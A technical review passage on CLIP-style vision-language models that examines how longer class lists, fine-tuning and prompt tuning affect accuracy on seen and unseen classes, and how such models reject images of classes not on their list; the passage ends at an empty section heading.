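Both measures average over many random orders of the groups, and stability also averages over the choice of the first group. Stability isolates the loss on classes already on the list because it adds only new names, whereas extensibility adds new pictures as well.

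| Model | Own group's names only | Extensibility | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-101 | 68.3% | 55.4% | 54.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 78.0% | 69.6% | 68.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 79.7% | 72.6% | 72.0% |
| ViT-B/16 with tuned prompts | 83.6% | 76.9% | 76.7% |

The three versions of CLIP differ in their image encoder, and the strongest is in the third row. Its accuracy drops from 79.7% to 72.6%, but 72.6% is an average over lists of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100 names, so accuracy with all 100 must be lower.

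The loss also varies a lot between groups. With ViT-B/32, accuracy on insects was 81.2% when the model chose among five insect names, and fell to 57.0% when the list also included the other 19 groups. On flowers, the average loss was about half a point. Longer lists had less effect on two sets of ImageNet groups, where ViT-B/16 lost about two points of stability.

Ren and colleagues then searched a large dictionary of nouns for the three extra class names that lowered accuracy most on CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes such as horse, ship and automobile. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" reduced accuracy by 52.7 percentage points. Nobody would add these words by accident, so this is a worst case, but it shows that three names can do far more harm than 95 ordinary ones.

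### Harder choices or a faulty model

Some of this loss would occur with any classifier. A person choosing only between a bee and a butterfly will make fewer mistakes than one who must also consider spiders and worms, especially when the photograph is blurred and 32 pixels wide.

The last row of the table helps to estimate how much of the loss is of this kind. For the model in that row, the researchers tuned the words around the class names, using 16 labelled pictures of each of the 100 classes on the full list, a method covered in the next section. The tuned model still lost 6.9 points of stability, compared with 7.7 for plain ViT-B/16. Most of the loss on CIFAR-100 therefore seems to come from the pictures and the image encoder, which the two models share, and only a little from poor class texts.

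A longer class list does almost no harm by itself. In another test, Ren and colleagues combined collections of flowers, pet breeds and car models, a few hundred names in all. Stability fell by 0.1 points or less for every model they tried. Apparently, a CLIP flower classifier can have all the car models on its list without mistaking flowers for cars.

When they instead combined CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, stability fell by 25 to 34 points. The classes in these collections overlap. For example, CIFAR-10 has "cat" and ImageNet has "tiger cat", so the model is marked wrong if it answers "tiger cat" for a picture labelled "cat", even though both names may be right. Ren and colleagues treat the drop as instability in CLIP, but I think much of it comes from this flaw in the scoring.

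The same objection applies to part of the 52.7 points. "Equidae" is the horse family, so it is a correct name for a horse, and "bitmap" is correct for any small digital photograph. But no photograph of a car shows its insurance, so a model that chooses "automobile insurance" has matched a word instead of the thing in the picture. Horses make up only a tenth of CIFAR-10, so if the model chooses "equidae" only for horses, that name accounts for at most ten points.

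### Small margins between class names

Ren and colleagues trace the losses to small margins. A picture's margin is its similarity to the right name minus its similarity to the most similar wrong name. With ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, the average similarity was 0.26 between pictures and their right names and 0.20 between pictures and names in general, and the median margin was 0.005. At a temperature of 0.01, that margin is a logit difference of 0.5, which gives probabilities of about 62% and 38% in a choice between two names. If a new name's similarity to the picture is even slightly higher than the right name's, the model misclassifies the picture.

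The small median margin is less informative than it looks, because the classifier's answer depends only on the order of the similarities. Multiplying them all by ten would raise the median margin to 0.05 without changing any answers. A positive median means only that the classifier is right at least half the time. Explaining the losses requires knowing why wrong names have similarities so close to the correct name's.

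The proposed reason is that CLIP's text features are crowded together. Its training pulls captions towards pictures but does little to push similar captions apart. Ren and colleagues measure the crowding by

text uniformity = log of the average of exp(−2 × ‖t_i − t_j‖²)

over pairs of class texts, where a lower value means that the texts are further apart. CLIP with ViT-B/16 scores −0.97. DeCLIP and SLIP, two models with extra training objectives, score −2.96 and −2.86.

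The results for these two models only weakly support the explanation. DeCLIP lost 7.9 points of extensibility, slightly less than the 8.4 lost by a CLIP model with the same type of image encoder. SLIP lost 12.8, much more than the 7.1 lost by its CLIP counterpart. SLIP learned from far less data, which may account for the difference, but well-separated names aren't enough by themselves.

Ren and colleagues also tried to widen the margins directly by adding real captions to each class text, such as "Wooden bridge over a mountain river" for "bridge". The median margin doubled to 0.01, but stability on CIFAR-100 rose by only 1.7 points.

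Better evidence that competition between names matters comes from Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*. CLIP's picture features and text features lie in separate regions, and several methods try to bring them closer. Sato and colleagues moved the average picture and the average text towards each other by increasing amounts and measured accuracy on ten collections. The gap shrank steadily, but accuracy rose only at first and then fell. Before the features return to length one, the shift changes the score of class c by

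−α × (g · t_c) + terms that are equal for every class

where α is the strength of the shift, g is the average picture minus the average text, and t_c is the class text. Names that point away from g gain on the others whatever the picture shows. As expected, these names attracted more predictions, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.74 over the ten collections. Raising the similarity between pictures and texts in general is therefore of little use if some wrong names gain more than the right ones.

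### Longer lists on newer models

The three versions of CLIP in the table suggest that a better image encoder reduces the loss, but few researchers have repeated the test on newer models. The closest recent evidence comes from segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a picture. In *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps*, Yan (2026) trained a small additional layer on 171 class names, using features from many newer model families, including SigLIP 2, EVA02 and MetaCLIP. When Yan tested the layer on other lists, many classes received no pixels. Well over 90% of the lost pixels went to a class with a similar name. For example, pixels of a palm were labeled "tree", and pixels of a pool table were labeled "table".

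Much of this damage comes from the extra training, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of a longer list. But Yan also found that, even without extra training, adding a name close to an existing one shifted pixels from the existing class to the new one, and that the same happened in several published systems. Similar names therefore still compete in systems newer than the original CLIP. Here again, the test counts "tree" as wrong for a palm, although the answer is true.

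A class name can also hurt performance if it isn't a word people normally use. Yan renamed classes without changing the images or lengthening the class list. Renaming "curtain" to "drape" cut the overlap between the predicted and true regions from 54.9% to 21.6%, while renaming "flag" to "banner" raised the overlap for that class from 0 to 28.5%.

Other systems show a milder decline. *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* (2024) describes NOVIC, which uses CLIP features to generate an object's name instead of choosing one from a user's list. Its accuracy dropped slowly as its training covered more of a large noun dictionary. The largest drop came when the number of objects nearly quadrupled, and that drop tended to be larger on tests with many classes or fine distinctions. Miller and colleagues found that longer lists also fail as a way to reject unknown inputs, which a later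 section discusses.

### Were the unseen classes really unseen?

CLIP needs no labelled pictures of zebras, but a web photograph captioned "zebra at a waterhole" is very close to a labelled example. If CLIP learned from thousands of such photographs, its success on zebras is weak evidence that it can name something new.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted such examples. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test collections and searched the training data of ten CLIP models. A concept counted as present only if its words appeared in the caption and an automatic tagger also found it in the picture. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

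accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of matching pairs)

If going from 100 to 1,000 examples raises accuracy by ten points, the next ten points require 10,000 examples. This pattern held for every model and training collection examined, and a similar one held for models that generate images.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether accuracy is higher on common concepts simply because the training data contains more near-copies of their test pictures. They took a collection of 200 million pairs and removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets. Accuracy fell considerably, but the relationship with frequency remained, as it did in a model trained on 30 million synthetic pairs.

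They then built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Many rare concepts are species with close relatives, so similar names may explain some of that gap, rather than a lack of examples. The gap narrowed for larger models, which gained about 1.6 points on the rare concepts for every point they gained on ImageNet.

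The logarithmic line describes how accuracy grows with the number of examples, but it is undefined at zero examples, the case that matters most for a new class. A model may still learn something useful about that class from related concepts. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that CLIP benefited from training on concepts outside the test classes, so the number of examples of a class does not account for everything that helps the model recognize it.

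In two of Yan's segmentation tests, a class's frequency predicted whether it would lose its pixels less well (AUROC 0.49 and 0.69) than the similarity of its name to the nearest name in the extra training did (AUROC 0.87 and 0.88). Even a common class can disappear after extra training if its name is far from the names in that training.

Adding a class name does almost nothing if the name was rare in the text encoder's training data. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that CLIP was only 3% accurate on iNaturalist, a dataset of species photos, when the class names were scientific. Replacing each name with visual attributes chosen from a few pictures raised accuracy to 7.25%. Adding the Latin name of a newly described beetle will probably help little, and the attributes help only if some pictures of the beetle already exist.

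### OODConceptBench

In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 vision-language models on OODConceptBench, the largest recent test of unusual concepts. It has 30,752 pictures of 560 concepts in seven categories, including recent things, fictional things, cultural items, fine textures, and objects with misleading text on them. On a hard subset of 14,285 pictures, the models recognised between 0.5% and 59.6% of the concepts pictured. The average on this subset was 22.8% for models released in 2021, 48.4% for 2022, 41.1% for 2023, 51.4% for 2024 and 52.4% for 2025.

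These percentages are not classification accuracies. The model doesn't choose among names. It counts as recognising a picture x of concept a if

cos(x, "a photo of a") > Q

where Q is a threshold for each model. Luo and colleagues set Q with 2,000 ordinary pictures of digits, objects and pets, so that about 5% of them would exceed it for at least one of the benchmark's concepts. A picture of eggnog can fall just short of Q and still be more similar to "eggnog" than to any other name, in which case an ordinary CLIP classifier would get it right. It can also pass the threshold while "milkshake" scores higher. The benchmark therefore measures whether a similarity is high, while the effect of a longer list depends on which similarity is highest.

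The way the hard set was built raises more serious doubts. Luo and colleagues used one model, CLIP ViT-B/32, to remove pictures close to common or rare reference classes. From the rest, they selected pictures whose similarity to their own concepts, measured by the same model, was below 0.3031. The model's recognition threshold was 0.2949, so it could recognise only hard-set pictures with similarities between 0.2949 and 0.3031. It scored 60.5% on the full set and 15.0% on the hard set. All five models in the 2021 group belong to the same CLIP family, so much of the apparent progress from 2021 to 2022 probably comes from the filter.

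This selection may also have collected wrong labels. About 62% of the hard pictures came from web searches, and Luo and colleagues relied on the filters to remove ordinary search errors. But a picture returned by mistake will have a low similarity to its supposed concept, so the last filter tends to keep it. A model that fails to recognise the concept in such a picture is right, even though the label marks it wrong. A sample checked by people would have shown how often this happens.

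The other 38% of the hard pictures came from image generators. These pictures had somewhat higher similarities to their concepts than the web pictures did, perhaps because generators produce typical examples of a concept. Results on them may not predict results on real photographs well.

The yearly averages also compare very different models. The 0.5% belongs to a small model trained on little data, which is in the 2023 group along with another weak one. Without those two, the 2023 average rises from 41.1% to about 46%, and most of the dip disappears. The 59.6% belongs to EVA02-L/14, also from 2023, which has a larger image encoder than any model in the 2025 group. A fairer comparison uses models with the same basic size of encoder, ViT-B/16:

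| Year | Model | Full set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | OpenAI CLIP | 66.8% | 37.4% |
| 2022 | OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | 72.2% | 45.7% |
| 2023 | SigLIP | 67.7% | 46.4% |
| 2023 | DataComp, largest training set | 79.4% | 58.3% |
| 2024 | DFN | 75.7% | 52.8% |
| 2025 | SigLIP 2 | 74.3% | 54.4% |

SigLIP 2 does better than SigLIP on both sets, which shows progress within a family. But neither the 2024 nor the 2025 model matches the best one from 2023. This supports Luo and colleagues' claim that newer models are not always better at this task, although training data seems to matter more than the year. Results in some categories even got worse. On cultural items in the full set, the 2025 group averaged 66.2%, compared with 77.8% for the 2021 group.

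Luo and colleagues did not count how often their concepts occur in the models' training data, so a low score on the benchmark could mean either that a concept was missing from that data or that it was present but learned badly.

None of the 37 models is conversational, though many people now identify pictures by asking a chatbot. A conversational model processes the whole list before answering, so a new name can change how it scores the old ones, and the rule that old mistakes stay mistakes no longer applies. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that LLaVA, an early conversational model, did better than CLIP on sets of easily confused categories, and that a stronger language model increased the advantage. However, *MYOPIA* (2026), which reviews earlier work on CLIP, LLaVA, the Qwen-VL models and GPT-4o, notes that performance often declines when many classes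 have similar meanings.

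## What fine-tuning on familiar classes does to new ones

CLIP's accuracy without extra training is often too low for practical work. On half the classes in a collection of satellite photographs, it labels about 56% of the pictures correctly. Training it further, which is called fine-tuning, on sixteen labelled pictures from each of those classes raises this to 92%, but its accuracy on the other half of the classes falls from 64% to 55%. If an ecologist fine-tunes CLIP on wildebeest, buffalo and hyenas, it gets better at telling those three apart but may lose some of its ability to identify other animals, such as zebras, which was a reason for choosing CLIP.

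### Learning the words around the class name

The satellite figures come from CoOp, short for Context Optimization, the first prompt-tuning method for models like CLIP. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few learned vectors:

prompt for class i = [v_1, v_2, …, v_M, name of class i]

Each vector has the same length as a word embedding in the text encoder, and four vectors contain 2,048 numbers in total. Training uses the usual softmax loss on labelled pictures of seen classes and adjusts only these vectors, leaving both encoders unchanged. All classes share the vectors, so a user can still put a new class name in the last slot.

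In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested CoOp on eleven image datasets, including flowers, cars, textures and scenes. They split each dataset's classes in half, trained on 16 images per class from one half, and tested each half separately.

| Average of eleven collections | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, hand-written prompts | 69.3% | 74.2% |
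| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% |

Compared with CLIP, CoOp gained 13 points on seen classes and lost 11 on unseen ones. The loss may be slightly overstated, because CLIP's hand-written prompts had been tuned with every class in the test data. The loss also varied widely between datasets. Unseen accuracy barely changed on ImageNet but fell from 59.9% to 41.2% on textures. On food, CoOp did worse than CLIP even on the classes CoOp had trained on.

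Adding a name to CLIP's list does not change the scores of the other names. A learned prompt changes the text features of every class, but the training loss measures the effect only on seen classes.

CoCoOp (Zhou et al., 2022) adjusts the prompt to each image. A small network turns the image features into one extra vector, which CoCoOp adds to each of the shared prompt vectors. This recovers most of the accuracy lost on unseen classes but lowers accuracy on seen classes by about two percentage points. CoCoOp is slow because the text encoder processes all the class names again for every image. It was also still less accurate than plain CLIP on the unseen classes of seven datasets.

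CoCoOp's improvement is real, but it probably doesn't come from using information from the picture. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to fitting the prompt to each picture, which they say makes the prompt depend less on a particular set of classes. *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) later replaced the image information with fixed random noise and got better results on both seen and unseen classes.

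### Staying close to the original model

Another approach is to regularise the tuned model so that it stays close to the original. KgCoOp, for example, keeps the text features from the learned prompt close to those from a hand-written one. Hua and colleagues compared several such methods using OpenworldAUC, their measure that combines detection with naming in both groups. Over the same eleven collections, CoOp averaged 47.6%, KgCoOp 55.1%, and PromptSRC, which also tries to preserve the original model's knowledge, 58.2%. KgCoOp beat CoOp on every collection except the satellite pictures, where CLIP's own prompt works badly and staying close to it is presumably less helpful.

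A user can also fine-tune the whole model freely and go part of the way back afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call this WiSE-FT. It averages each weight of the original model with the same weight of the fine-tuned one:

θ = (1 − α) × θ_original + α × θ_fine-tuned

It is surprising that averaging works, since averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starts normally gives a network no better than chance. Here, however, the second network began as a copy of the first. The averaged model runs as fast as either of the two.

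| | ImageNet | Five altered versions of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beats both of the models it was made from on both tests. However, the altered versions contain sketches, paintings and odd viewpoints of the same ImageNet classes, so they test how well a model recognizes familiar classes in unfamiliar forms, not how it handles new classes.

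Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, tested weight averaging on unseen classes. They kept the text features of the class names fixed during fine-tuning, so the model could still accept new names, and trained on half the classes in each of nine datasets. Accuracy on the other half rose for all nine, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. In a counting task, they trained the model on pictures with 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects, and accuracy on pictures with 3, 7 or 10 objects rose from 59% to over 99%.

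So fine-tuning on some classes can help with others, the opposite of what happened with CoOp. Ilharco and colleagues used a larger image encoder and changed far more than a prompt. They compared the averaged model only with the original, so the gain may come as much from the fine-tuning as from the averaging. They also found that smaller models lose more on other tasks, and they too scored the two halves separately.

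### The missing choice between seen and unseen

Testing seen and unseen classes separately requires someone to sort the pictures into those two groups first. With camera-trap photographs, that sorting is part of the classifier's job.

Zhou and colleagues (2022) ran one test that combined the names of seen and unseen classes. CLIP scored 65.2%, CoOp 65.6% and CoCoOp 69.1%. CoOp's lead over CLIP, which was 13 points on seen classes alone, shrank to 0.4 points.

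*DeCoOp* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024, a different team with the same surnames) made this mixed test its main one. It showed that a method can improve results on one kind of test and worsen them on the other. With a small image encoder, the SHIP method raised the harmonic mean of the separate accuracies from 67.1% to 69.3% but lowered accuracy on the full list from 60.4% to 59.9%.

In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) investigated why fine-tuning lowers accuracy on unseen classes. They built CLIP's final layer from the class names, then fine-tuned it and the image encoder on half the classes in eight datasets. When the models could choose from all the classes, fine-tuning raised accuracy on seen classes from 59.3% to 86.4% but lowered it on unseen classes from 57.4% to 39.1%. When they could choose only from the unseen classes, accuracy did not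 fall. The fine-tuned models could still tell the unseen classes apart, but they too often labeled images of them as seen classes when those were also options.

This is the same bias found in earlier zero-shot learning. Training pictures never show an unseen class, so training lowers the scores of those classes. It lowers them all in nearly the same way, which leaves their order intact. The earlier remedy of adding a constant to every unseen class's score also applies here, and Mai and colleagues used it.

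| All names competing | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.3% | 57.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.4% | 39.1% |
| Constant from average score gap | 85.3% | 48.2% |
| Constant from pretend-unseen classes | 47.1% | 67.8% |
| Best constant, chosen on the test data | 75.6% | 62.8% |

With the best constant, the fine-tuned model does better than the original on both seen and unseen classes. But choosing that constant requires labelled pictures of the unseen classes. The two ways of estimating it from the training data gave very different values, and one left the model worse on seen classes than it was before fine-tuning.

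Whether to add a constant depends on how common the unseen classes are. If all mistakes matter equally, the cautious constant in the third row reduces the total number of mistakes only when more than about 11% of pictures show unseen classes, and the best constant does so only when more than 31% do. At a site where 5% of pictures show unseen classes, plain fine-tuning makes the fewest mistakes, even though it performs worst on the zebras.

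Adjusting scores by a constant cannot fully restore CoOp's accuracy on unseen classes, because it lost 11 points even when only unseen names were available. Averaging the weights also seems insufficient. Mai and colleagues cite an earlier study that tried this with all class names as options and found that it did not preserve accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning.

### Sorting first, then naming

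If tuning helps with seen classes and harms unseen ones, a system could use the tuned prompt for pictures of seen classes and the original CLIP for the rest. It would then need a way to tell which pictures show seen classes.

Zhou and colleagues (2024) began with a simple version, in which plain CLIP assigns a probability to every name on the full list. If the highest probability for a seen name exceeds the highest for an unseen name, CLIP classifies the picture with CoOp's prompt. Otherwise, plain CLIP classifies it.

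| All names competing | Unseen pictures | All pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.5% | 63.9% |
| CoOp | 57.7% | 65.6% |
| Simple combination | 68.2% | 68.0% |

If half the test pictures show seen classes, these figures imply that accuracy on those classes is roughly 62% for CLIP, 73% for CoOp and 68% for the combination. The combination is more accurate than CLIP on both seen and unseen classes, but it keeps only about half of CoOp's gain on the seen ones.

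DeCoOp itself trains the sorting step. It has no pictures of unseen classes, so it treats some of the seen classes as new. It trains a prompt to give confident answers on the remaining classes and spread-out probabilities on the ones treated as new. It trains three of these detectors on different splits, so that every seen class is treated as new at least once. Each detector has its own classifier for the pictures it accepts, and plain CLIP with several hand-written prompts classifies the rest.

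The detectors tell the two groups apart well. Judged by the top probability among seen names, their AUROC was 91.6%, compared with 80.7% for CLIP. Accuracy on the full list rose only 1.7 points over the simple combination, to 69.7%. One reason may be that the simple combination also uses the unseen names, so it separated the groups better than CLIP's AUROC suggests.

### A separate prompt for each job

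Hua and colleagues argue that one prompt cannot work equally well for detection, seen classes and unseen classes, because each task needs different training images and a different objective. They use a gated mixture of prompts to divide the tasks among several prompts.

1. **Seen classes.** One prompt learns to name the seen classes from all the labelled pictures, much as in CoOp.
2. **Pretend-new classes.** The method splits the seen classes into "old" and "new" several times, as DeCoOp does, and gives each split its own detector prompt.
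3. **Ranking.** A detector assigns each picture a score r between 0 and 1, which should be higher for old classes. Training takes one picture from each side and reduces the loss

   (1 − [r(old) − r(new)])²

   which is smallest when the old picture scores 1 and the new one 0.
4. **Gating.** Each pair gets a weight that grows with the scores the two classifiers give to the correct names. Ranking a pair correctly achieves little if the system will misname one of the pictures anyway, so the detectors concentrate on pairs that it can get fully right.
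5. **Unseen classes.** The third prompt is CLIP's ordinary hand-written one. The method never trains it, because the only available pictures show seen classes and would bias it towards them.
6. **Use.** A new picture gets the highest score from any detector. Above a threshold, the first prompt chooses among the seen names. Below it, the untouched prompt chooses among the unseen ones.

Across the eleven collections, OpenworldAUC averaged 47.8% for untuned CLIP and 47.6% for CoOp, so CoOp's tuning did not improve the average on this measure. DeCoOp reached 58.8% and the gated mixture 60.9%. The gated mixture was best on eight collections, sometimes by less than a tenth of a point, and other methods beat it on the other three, which cover aircraft, satellite pictures and human actions.

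A score of 60.9% is better than it looks, because OpenworldAUC multiplies the two accuracies. A system with a perfect detector, which sent every picture of a seen class to CoOp and every picture of an unseen class to CLIP, would average about 63.5%, based on the accuracies that Zhou and colleagues published in 2022 for each collection. The gated mixture scores within three points of that, though its own prompt for seen classes may be better than CoOp's, in which case sorting errors lower its score by more than the difference. Better detection alone could not raise the score much further. The rest of the shortfall comes from misnaming pictures within each group, and on unseen classes the system is only as good as the CLIP model it started from.

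### Adapting with an incomplete class list

All these methods need labelled pictures. An ecologist who has only unlabelled photographs can let CLIP label them, keep the most confident labels and tune a prompt on those. Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* that this assumes CLIP has a complete list of class names to choose from. If the photographs include zebras but the list does not, CLIP may label them as horses, and the tuning then trains the model to repeat that mistake.

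Qin and colleagues withheld 20% of the class names during tuning on eight datasets, then tested on the full list. Plain CLIP scored 54.8%. Six of the nine existing adaptation methods scored lower, and the best reached 56.1%. With 30% of the names withheld, seven scored lower than plain CLIP.

The paper's own method, label space reconstruction, creates stand-ins for the missing names. It first trains a small network to turn image features into artificial words, using photographs that CLIP has confidently matched to the listed names. The training aims to make the text encoder's output for these words resemble its features for the right class name. The method then produces artificial words for every photograph, groups the results into twice as many clusters as there are listed names, and drops the smallest clusters. Each remaining cluster is named with the artificial words of its most typical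 photograph. The method trains the prompt on the real and artificial names together, so a group of zebra photographs can have its own label even if "zebra" isn't a listed name. At test time, the system uses only real names.

Accuracy rose to 58.5% with 20% of the names missing and 57.7% with 30% missing. Most of the gain came from the artificial names. In a test on six collections with 40% missing, tuning on the listed names alone raised accuracy from 55.2% to 55.5%, and adding the artificial ones raised it to 57.5%. The method also improved PE-Core, a stronger vision-language model from 2025, by nearly three points, so the problem is not limited to CLIP.

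On the omitted classes, the method mostly kept CLIP's accuracy and exceeded it only in some settings. Unlike CoOp and DeCoOp, it had the advantage of unlabelled photographs of those classes, which would not be available during tuning for a species that arrives later.

### Reduced, but not removed

The trade-off is much smaller than it was with CoOp. A user can now tune a model on familiar classes, gain several points of accuracy on them, and keep roughly the original accuracy on the others. Mai and colleagues' results also show that a model can learn the seen classes without losing what it had learned about the rest.

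The remaining problem is choosing between the seen and unseen groups. Any rule that moves doubtful pictures towards the unseen names will also mislabel some wildebeest that were named correctly, and the right setting depends on classes for which the user has no labelled pictures. Pretend-new classes are a reasonable substitute, but they come from the same collection as the seen ones. If the real new classes look different, a threshold tuned on the substitutes may be too high or too low.

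## Rejecting what is not on a vision-language model's list

CLIP's training data almost certainly contains thousands of captioned zebras, but if an ecologist leaves "zebra" off the class list, CLIP returns "wildebeest" or some other wrong name. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the open-set problem by the list, so a picture is unknown if its class is not on it, however often that class appeared in training.

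### Taking the right name off the list

Miller and colleagues tested six models on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, using each photograph twice. First, they give the model a list of all 1,000 class names and count the right answers. Then they remove the name of the photograph's own class. The remaining 999 names are all wrong, so the model makes an error unless it rejects the photograph. Because the same photographs serve as known and unknown, differences in lighting or background cannot reveal which ones are unknown.

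They then set a threshold on the model's confidence and measure two quantities:

recall = accepted right answers from the first pass / all right answers from the first pass

precision = accepted right answers from the first pass / (the same + accepted answers from the second pass)

This recall counts only pictures that the model would have named correctly, so a recall of 95% means rejecting one correct answer in twenty. For CLIP, that lowers accuracy on listed classes from 62.1% to 59.0%. The threshold still left most of the errors from the second pass. Even with the best of three confidence scores for each model, precision at 95% recall was between 46% and 58%. CLIP still gave a listed name to about 69% of the photographs whose class was missing, and LanguageBind, the best of the six models, did so for about 53%. A threshold strict enough for 95% precision kept at most 11.1% of the correct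 answers.

The precision figures apply when half of all pictures show unlisted classes. If only five in 100 did, LanguageBind would correctly name about 71 of the 100 and give wrong names to fewer than three pictures of unlisted classes, a precision of 96%. It would also misname up to 20 pictures of listed classes, but this precision does not include those errors.

The test is also hard. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, so removing the name of one breed leaves several closely related breeds on the list. Sometimes a remaining name may even be correct, as with the two overlapping classes called "maillot".

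Miller and colleagues report that confidence scores are worse at catching unlisted classes than at catching ordinary mistakes. At 95% precision, ImageBind kept 57.1% of its right answers when the errors were ordinary mistakes, but only 5.0% when they were the second pass's errors on unlisted classes. Much of that gap must come from the number of errors, since there were 11,595 ordinary mistakes and 50,000 errors on unlisted classes. Confidence scores separated right answers from both kinds of error about equally well overall, with an AUROC, which does not depend on the number of errors, of 83.4% for ordinary mistakes and 82.8% for unlisted classes. Even so, a small group of very confident errors can greatly reduce precision at a strict threshold.

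Object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them, did worse. On 4,952 photographs of street and household scenes, seven detectors that accept any class list produced between about 113,000 and 1.5 million wrongly named boxes when the right names were missing from the list. Most of these boxes had low confidence, but so did many correct ones. At 95% recall, precision was at most 21.9%. Vaze and colleagues' earlier finding that more accurate models reject better held for the six classifiers but not for the detectors.

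### Random words and longer lists

One way to have a vision-language model reject pictures of unlisted classes is to add meaningless names to its list. Miller and colleagues generated random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", and rejected a picture whenever one of these strings was its closest match.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision at 95% recall | Accuracy with 2,500 random words | Unlisted pictures still named |
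|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1% | 46.2% | 57.3% | 70% |
| ALIGN | 65.2% | 48.1% | 61.2% | 75% |
| CoCa | 63.4% | 46.8% | 58.2% | 69% |
| ImageBind | 76.8% | 56.3% | 68.4% | 46% |
| SigLIP | 75.7% | 52.1% | 69.0% | 52% |
| LanguageBind | 78.5% | 58.4% | 69.1% | 42% |

For ImageBind, the nonsense words cut the errors on removed classes from 50,000 to 22,872, but the model also gave a nonsense word to more than 4,000 pictures that it had previously named correctly. If all mistakes matter equally, the words help only when more than about 13% of pictures show unlisted classes. For the other five models, this threshold is between 12% and 14%, although the numbers of errors removed and added differ greatly between models.

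A plain threshold can work as well as random words. With 500 random words, ImageBind had an accuracy of 71.7% and still gave listed labels to about 29,200 pictures of things not on the list. With a threshold on the entropy of its probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, accuracy was 73.0% and about 28,300 such errors remained. The words are more useful alongside a threshold. Adding 2,500 of them to a softmax threshold raised ImageBind's precision at 95% recall from 52.8% to 66.1%. CLIP's precision rose only from 46.2% to 49.8%, because the words mainly removed errors that CLIP had already made with low confidence.

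No one can predict which nonsense words will help a model reject images of unlisted classes. The string "awy" worked unusually well for ImageBind. Miller and colleagues also tried drawing random text features directly instead of using words. Using 2,500 of these had almost no effect on CoCa but cut SigLIP's accuracy on listed classes to 21.1%.

Adding real nouns to the list made rejection of unlisted pictures worse in tests by Miller and colleagues, even though a list with every noun would leave nothing unlisted. They took the nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning, and chose ones related to the ImageNet classes but not their closest relatives. Accuracy on the original classes also fell as the list grew, as Ren and colleagues had found.

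### Maximum concept matching

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed the standard rejection score for these models. Maximum concept matching, or MCM, is the largest softmax probability over the listed names:

MCM(x) = max_i exp(s_i/τ) / [exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_K/τ)]

Here s_i is the cosine similarity between the picture and name i, and K is the number of names. MCM uses a softmax temperature of 1, instead of CLIP's usual value of about 0.01. With the similarities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.24 from the earlier zebra example, CLIP's own temperature gives wildebeest 84%, while MCM gives it 33.9%, barely above one third. The order of the names stays the same, so the model would still choose the same name.

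A score that hardly moves may seem useless, but a threshold needs only a ranking of pictures. When τ is 1 and the similarities differ little, the formula is close to

MCM(x) ≈ (1/K) × (1 + largest similarity − average similarity)

MCM therefore measures how far the best name's similarity exceeds the average. Suppose two photographs both have a best similarity of 0.27, but their average similarities are 0.15 and 0.22. A threshold on raw similarity treats them alike, while MCM gives the first a higher score. On ImageNet, with four collections of scenes, textures and wild species as the unknowns, MCM averaged a false-positive rate of 42.7% at 95% retention, against 69.1% for the largest raw similarity. Miller and colleagues also found raw similarity the weakest of their three scores.

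The explanation assumes that a picture of something not on the list matches all the listed names about equally. That is reasonable for a photograph of gravel, but a photograph of a zebra will match a few names much better than the rest if the list includes horses and donkeys.

Longer lists also make rejection harder. The average false-positive rate was 0.3% with ten ImageNet classes on the list and 32.6% with 100. For a list of car models, the rate was 0.08%, since nothing in the unknown collections looks much like a particular make of car.

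Ming and colleagues stress that MCM needs no training, but their results show that training can help. They fitted an ordinary classification layer to the features of a larger CLIP model, which raised accuracy on the listed classes from 73.3% to 84.1%. With the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, the trained version had a false-positive rate of 29.4%, compared with 38.2% for untrained MCM. An ecologist with labelled pictures could have used them to improve both accuracy and the false-positive rate.

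### Generating names for the unknown

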